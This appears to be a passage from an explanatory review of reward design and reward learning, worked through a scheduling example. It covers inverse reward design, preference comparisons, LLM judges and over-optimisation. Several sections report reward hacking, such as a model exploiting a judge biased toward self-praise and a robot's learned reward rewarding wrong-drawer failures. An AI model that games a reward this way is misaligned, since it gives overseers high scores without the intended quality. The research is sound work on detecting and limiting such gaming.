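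Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when that claim holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the preferences rank any two options, or treat them as equal.
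- **Transitivity:** the preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if one option lies between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- **Consistency over time:** putting the same first step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor.

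The earlier examples violate some of these conditions. An operator who averages each score and judges by the lower average is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), but prefers a 50% chance of each, which averages (5, 5), to either one. This violates independence. A strict priority on deadlines violates continuity, because no chance of lateness is small enough to accept in return for less slowdown.

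An operator who judges each schedule separately by the lower of its two totals violates neither condition. A single reward can represent this goal if the program receives that lower total as its reward when the schedule ends. The balanced schedule then earns 4 and each extreme earns 0. This reward isn't a weighted sum of the two objectives, and calculating it requires a record of both totals.

The need for a record of past events explains much of the apparent conflict between the formal results. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It proves that such a reward can rank all policies the way a multi-objective goal does only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict priorities, limits and maximising the lowest average score among the objectives. The paper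 reaches a similar conclusion about risk aversion, which Silver and colleagues list among the things a reward can represent. The two claims are compatible because Silver and colleagues allow the environment to depend on everything that has happened so far.

Ranking every policy is also a demanding test. Skalse and Abate show that some reward can always make a particular policy the best one, provided the policy doesn't choose at random or change over time. They still require a full ranking because training on difficult problems rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

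For scheduling, these results support Vamplew and colleagues' position on design, though they don't refute the hypothesis about intelligence. There may be a reward under which the right schedule scores highest, but an engineer who doesn't already know the right schedule has no easy way to find that reward. Stating a limit or a priority directly is often simpler.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that a program that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change their priorities. If a scheduler has separate estimates of slowdown and lateness for the policies it has learned, it can switch policies as soon as the operator tightens a deadline. A scheduler that has received only the weighted total can't tell how much of that total came from lateness, so it would have to learn again.

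## Inferring the intended reward from designers and users

Limits, priorities and adjustable weights still depend on someone stating the goal correctly. Other methods treat the true objective as unknown and estimate it from evidence such as a designer's reward function, people's choices between outcomes, experts' decisions or a plain-language description.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations, not as a definition of the goal everywhere. Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training setting:

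P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β reflects how reliably the designer chooses good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the true weight on lateness is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5, and an engineer who has only the ten-hour job in mind writes 3. For that job, weights of 3 and 5 both lead to the on-time schedule, while a weight of 1 leads to the late one. If the engineer was choosing among the same three values and β is 1, the choice of 3 implies a 10% probability that the true weight is 1, 44% that it is 3 and 46% that it is 5. The probability is slightly higher for 5 than for 3 because an engineer whose true weight was 5 would have been less likely to write 1 by mistake.

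The difference between a weight of 3 and a weight of 5 matters for the 20-hour job, which a scheduler that takes the 3 literally delivers two hours late. Maximising the expected return over all three possible weights makes the job just as late, because it is equivalent to using their average of 3.7, which is below the job's threshold of 3.99. To make use of the uncertainty about the weight, the scheduler has to plan cautiously or ask the engineer.

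Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contained dirt and grass but no lava, so the written reward had no meaningful value for lava. On the test maps, 5% of the ground was lava. The robot sampled many rewards that fitted the written one and chose the route whose lowest score across those rewards was highest. It reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, whereas a robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through it.

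In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, and nobody had told it that lava existed. Cautious planning still helped, but it worked less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

A worst case also needs a reference point, and the choice of reference can determine which schedule a cautious scheduler picks. For the 20-hour job with weights 1, 3 and 5, the late schedule's worst result relative to the on-time schedule is −2.02, so the scheduler delivers on time. The on-time schedule's worst result relative to the late schedule is −5.98, so with that reference the scheduler delivers late. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the most success using average behaviour on the training maps as the reference, which in the scheduling example would favour delivering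 on time.

The method can reduce the harm from a designer's oversights, but only if the set of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. If the job records don't show which customers face penalties for late delivery, the method can't infer this from a lateness weight. Caution also makes the robot miss opportunities, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show whether real designers make the kind of errors assumed in the model.

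The model also assumes that the engineer chose 3 because it worked on the training queue. If 3 was instead the operator's real exchange rate, the inference discards useful information. A follow-up question could settle this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential.

### Learning from comparisons

Most people find it easier to choose between two schedules than to assign a number to an hour of lateness. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes *preference-based reward learning*, in which a person picks the better outcome from each pair shown, and a program looks for a reward function that explains those choices.

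If the manager of the five-job machine prefers the on-time schedule to running all the short jobs first, then −6.24 is greater than −2.28 − 2w, so the lateness weight w is above 1.98. If the manager also prefers the on-time schedule with the 20-hour job, w is above 3.99. If the manager prefers the late schedule instead, w is between 1.98 and 3.99. A 15-hour job due at hour 17 has a threshold of 2.99, so asking the manager about it would almost exactly halve that range.

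People don't always answer consistently, so most methods treat the answers as noisy. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write in a form equivalent to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)/t))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two outcomes, and t sets the amount of noise. Training adjusts the reward function to make the observed answers as probable as possible.

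If the true weight is 3 and t is 1, the manager chooses the on-time schedule for the ten-hour job 88% of the time. For the 15-hour job, the two schedules are almost equally good, so the manager chooses between them almost at random. The questions that would narrow the range fastest are therefore the ones people answer least reliably.

Real people's answers can be very noisy. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, used crowd-sourced comparisons for two simulated walking robots. The answers matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for one robot and 64% for the other, partly because people declared 10–15% of pairs a tie.

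Inconsistent answers can also mean that the reward leaves something out. Suppose the manager accepts lateness for the ten-hour job, which implies a weight below 1.98, but not for the 20-hour job, which implies a weight above 3.99. No single weight fits both answers. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives the midpoint, 2.985, which leads to delivering the ten-hour job on time and the 20-hour job late, the opposite of what the manager chose. If the 20-hour job belongs to a customer whose contract includes a penalty, a separate weight for such customers would explain both answers.

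A missing feature is harder to notice when the answers are consistent. The manager might prefer the on-time schedule because the customer who owns the long job has complained about waiting, not because of the due date. The program would still learn a high weight on lateness, and if that customer submitted a long job with no due date, the scheduler would put it last.

### From objectives to features to weights

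*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing a reward function's features as well as its weights. Knox also led the review of driving rewards that the sanity checks described earlier come from.

The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. In a driving example, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes both matter because they reduce cost, so cost becomes a fundamental objective. The designer then chooses a way to measure each fundamental objective, such as the price of the trip in dollars.

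This usually produces more measures than the reward needs. The next step is to draw a graph of which measures affect which others and give each one a cost. A measure doesn't need its own term in the reward if the reward already accounts for everything that directly affects it. For example, waiting time and running time together determine response time, so a reward that includes both can leave response time out. Shi and Knox prove that a standard network-flow algorithm finds the sufficient set of measures with the lowest total cost.

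Following this rule can remove a necessary term from the reward. Completion time and due date together determine tardiness, so a reward with only those two terms would satisfy the rule. But no weighted sum of them equals tardiness, which is zero for every early job. As with average lateness, the scheduler would learn to minimise average completion time and ignore the due dates. A designer can avoid this by checking that a weighted sum of the remaining terms can still express each objective.

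The last step sets the weights through comparisons. Each answer rules out every combination of weights on one side of a boundary, and the next question places a new boundary through the centre of what remains. The example of the 15-hour job did this for a single weight. The method invents pairs of outcomes instead of taking them from recorded behaviour, so it can put the boundary exactly where it is needed and round the numbers to make them easier to read. The number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of terms, and each tenfold increase in the weights' precision adds roughly the same number of questions per term.

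Shi and Knox emphasise that the answers can never contradict each other, because the method skips questions that earlier answers have settled. This also means it can't detect a mistake. Under the noise assumed above, a manager with a true weight of 3 gives the wrong answer about the ten-hour job 12% of the time. The method then rules out every weight above 1.98, and all later questions concern weights below that. Correct answers from then on push the estimate up towards 1.98 but never past it, so optimising the final reward makes the ten-hour job two hours late. Repeating some questions would expose the error but take more of the manager's time.

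The paper supports the framework with proofs and known results about how many questions are needed. It reports no experiments or user studies, so it is unclear whether people can list their objectives well enough, or answer the invented comparisons reliably enough, for the procedure to work.

### Learning from experts' schedules

Experienced planners reveal their priorities in the schedules they make. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which an expert's behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the problem is ill-posed, because many reward functions can lead to the same best policy. If a planner runs two short jobs before the ten-hour one, any lateness weight above 1.98 would explain the choice. A reward of zero for everything would also explain it, since all schedules would then be equally good.

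Few published studies apply these methods to scheduling. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) treats each decision by an expert as a set of comparisons between the task chosen and the tasks left waiting. A program learns from these comparisons to predict the best task to schedule next. The program copies the expert's choices without separately estimating how much lateness or waiting time matters.

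Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) estimated such weights in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, using 70 past plans from a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products. They used *inverse optimisation*, a method closely related to inverse reinforcement learning that works with a conventional planning model. They believe their study is the first to apply this kind of method to real production-planning data.

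An interview with a planner produced seven possible objectives, including low inventory costs, stock within set ranges, regular production cycles and few idle periods. The program then searched for the weights under which the past plans were closest to optimal. A model that minimised only inventory costs, the one cost that was easy to calculate, predicted much lower stock than the planners actually kept. In the seven-objective model, the weight on inventory costs was zero, while avoiding shortages and keeping cycles regular mattered most.

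The researchers turned the results into 11 statements about how the planners think, and an expert planner confirmed nine. In one of the two errors, the inferred weights suggested that planners balance idle periods against stock levels, but the expert said they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose. A few of the past plans contained short gaps, perhaps for reasons missing from the data, and a very high penalty on gaps would have made those plans look irrational. The other error, about when stock levels matter most, disappeared once the researchers let the weights vary over the planning period.

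Past schedules are easy to collect because they already exist, but they reflect habits, mistakes and outside constraints as well as what planners want. The interviews were therefore an important part of the method. Engineers could use weights like these in a reinforcement-learning reward, though Dixit and colleagues used them only to predict and explain plans.

### Language models as judges

A user can also describe the goal in words and let a language model judge whether the agent's behaviour meets it. This judgement serves as the reward, whereas the systems described earlier used a language model to write reward code before training.

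In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to judge whether a learning program's behavior met a user's goal. The prompt contained an explanation of the task, the goal or a few examples of it, a description of what the program had done, and a question about whether this met the goal. The program received a reward of 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The tasks were deciding whether to accept a share of some money, choosing outcomes in simple two-player games, and negotiating in a particular style.

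| Task | GPT-3's judgements correct | Program trained on them | Program trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting money | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 84% |

The last two columns show how often the trained programs behaved as intended. In the two-player games, the programs did better than the GPT-3 judgements they learned from because they had to find only one acceptable outcome, while GPT-3 had to identify all of them. In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and gave three examples of good or bad behaviour. They rated the resulting negotiator 3.7 out of 5 for matching their style, compared with 1.6 for one trained for the opposite style.

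For scheduling, a language model could judge whether a schedule satisfies a request such as "deliver long jobs on time unless everyone else has to wait too long". But the model would then decide how long is too long, and a yes-or-no reward would not show how much waiting it accepts in return for delivering a long job on time. Comparing its answers for 10-, 15- and 20-hour jobs would reveal this trade-off, as it would for a manager.

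Later language models are far more capable than GPT-3, but high agreement with people on a small sample can still be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge until its agreement with human labels reached 80% on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, agreement was only 51.9%.

Training against a judge can turn a small bias into a large drop in performance. In the experiments with deliberately biased judges described earlier, from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training. It scored 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, but only 36.1 after training with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise. In the six cases where hacking occurred, it began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the favoured feature already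 appeared more often in good answers, which made the bias harder to separate from real quality.

### When programs optimise a learned reward too hard

Like the hand-written proxies described earlier, a learned reward can stop matching the true reward once optimisation leads to unfamiliar behaviour. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the learned reward predicts people's answers well.

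Bakshi and Bose measured this with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. The robot started from a policy copied from demonstrations, tried 256 variations of its plan at each step and favoured those with the highest learned reward. To train that reward, one of the researchers had compared 300 pairs of video clips, and almost 98% of the definite answers matched the true ranking. Without any search, the copied policy opened the drawer in all ten runs. A gentle search opened it in all 20 runs, but a harder search never did. The planner used the exact physics of the simulation, so the failures came from the learned reward.

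More answers helped in some tasks but not others. With 2,000 simulated answers, harder search raised the true return from 899 to 948 on the drawer task but lowered it from 977 to 319 on a plate-sliding task.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the damage. The true gain from a search can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

(spread of the reward's errors across the plans) × √(N/k − 1)

when the planner spreads its choice evenly over the best k of N plans. For the best 64 of 256 plans, the second factor is 1.7, but for the single best plan, it is 16. Hard search therefore needs a much more accurate reward. Their safest remedy used 100 extra comparisons to estimate the spread and limited the search accordingly. It kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, so it prevented most of the damage but was still slightly worse than not searching at all. What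 helped most was collecting new labels on the behaviour that the planner itself produced. For a scheduler, this would mean showing the manager schedules from the trained policy and asking again.

A rising success rate doesn't prove that a learned reward is safe either. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model based on camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed with the wrong drawer open rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The reward model could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one, although it was good at distinguishing successes from failures overall, mainly because most failures involved little movement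 and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces, even if it isn't the highest-scoring one. Engineers can check whether training would encourage a failure by scoring each type of failure separately beforehand. In scheduling, they could compare the learned reward for schedules that neglect large jobs with the average learned reward for the current policy.

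More data makes a learned reward safer to optimise, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues derive a formula in which the best achievable improvement grows with

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Once log M is smaller than K, letting the policy move further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

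In their experiments with language models, a large reward model supplied the answers in place of people. The results fitted this formula well and clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M, but could barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. A scheduler with only two or three unknown weights should need far fewer comparisons, because each answer narrows the range of possible weights for every queue. But this advantage disappears if the features are wrong, since more answers would only make the program more certain of the wrong reward.

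Scheduling can also help to contain over-optimisation. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler for computer clusters that train language models on learned rewards. The scheduler stops a training job when its score on a separate quality test falls twice in a row, keeps the best saved version and gives the processors to other jobs. In simulations where most jobs used learned rewards, 98% of the jobs it stopped were over-optimising, and average completion time fell by 9%. The researchers built the rise and fall in quality into the simulated jobs, so real training runs may be harder to judge.
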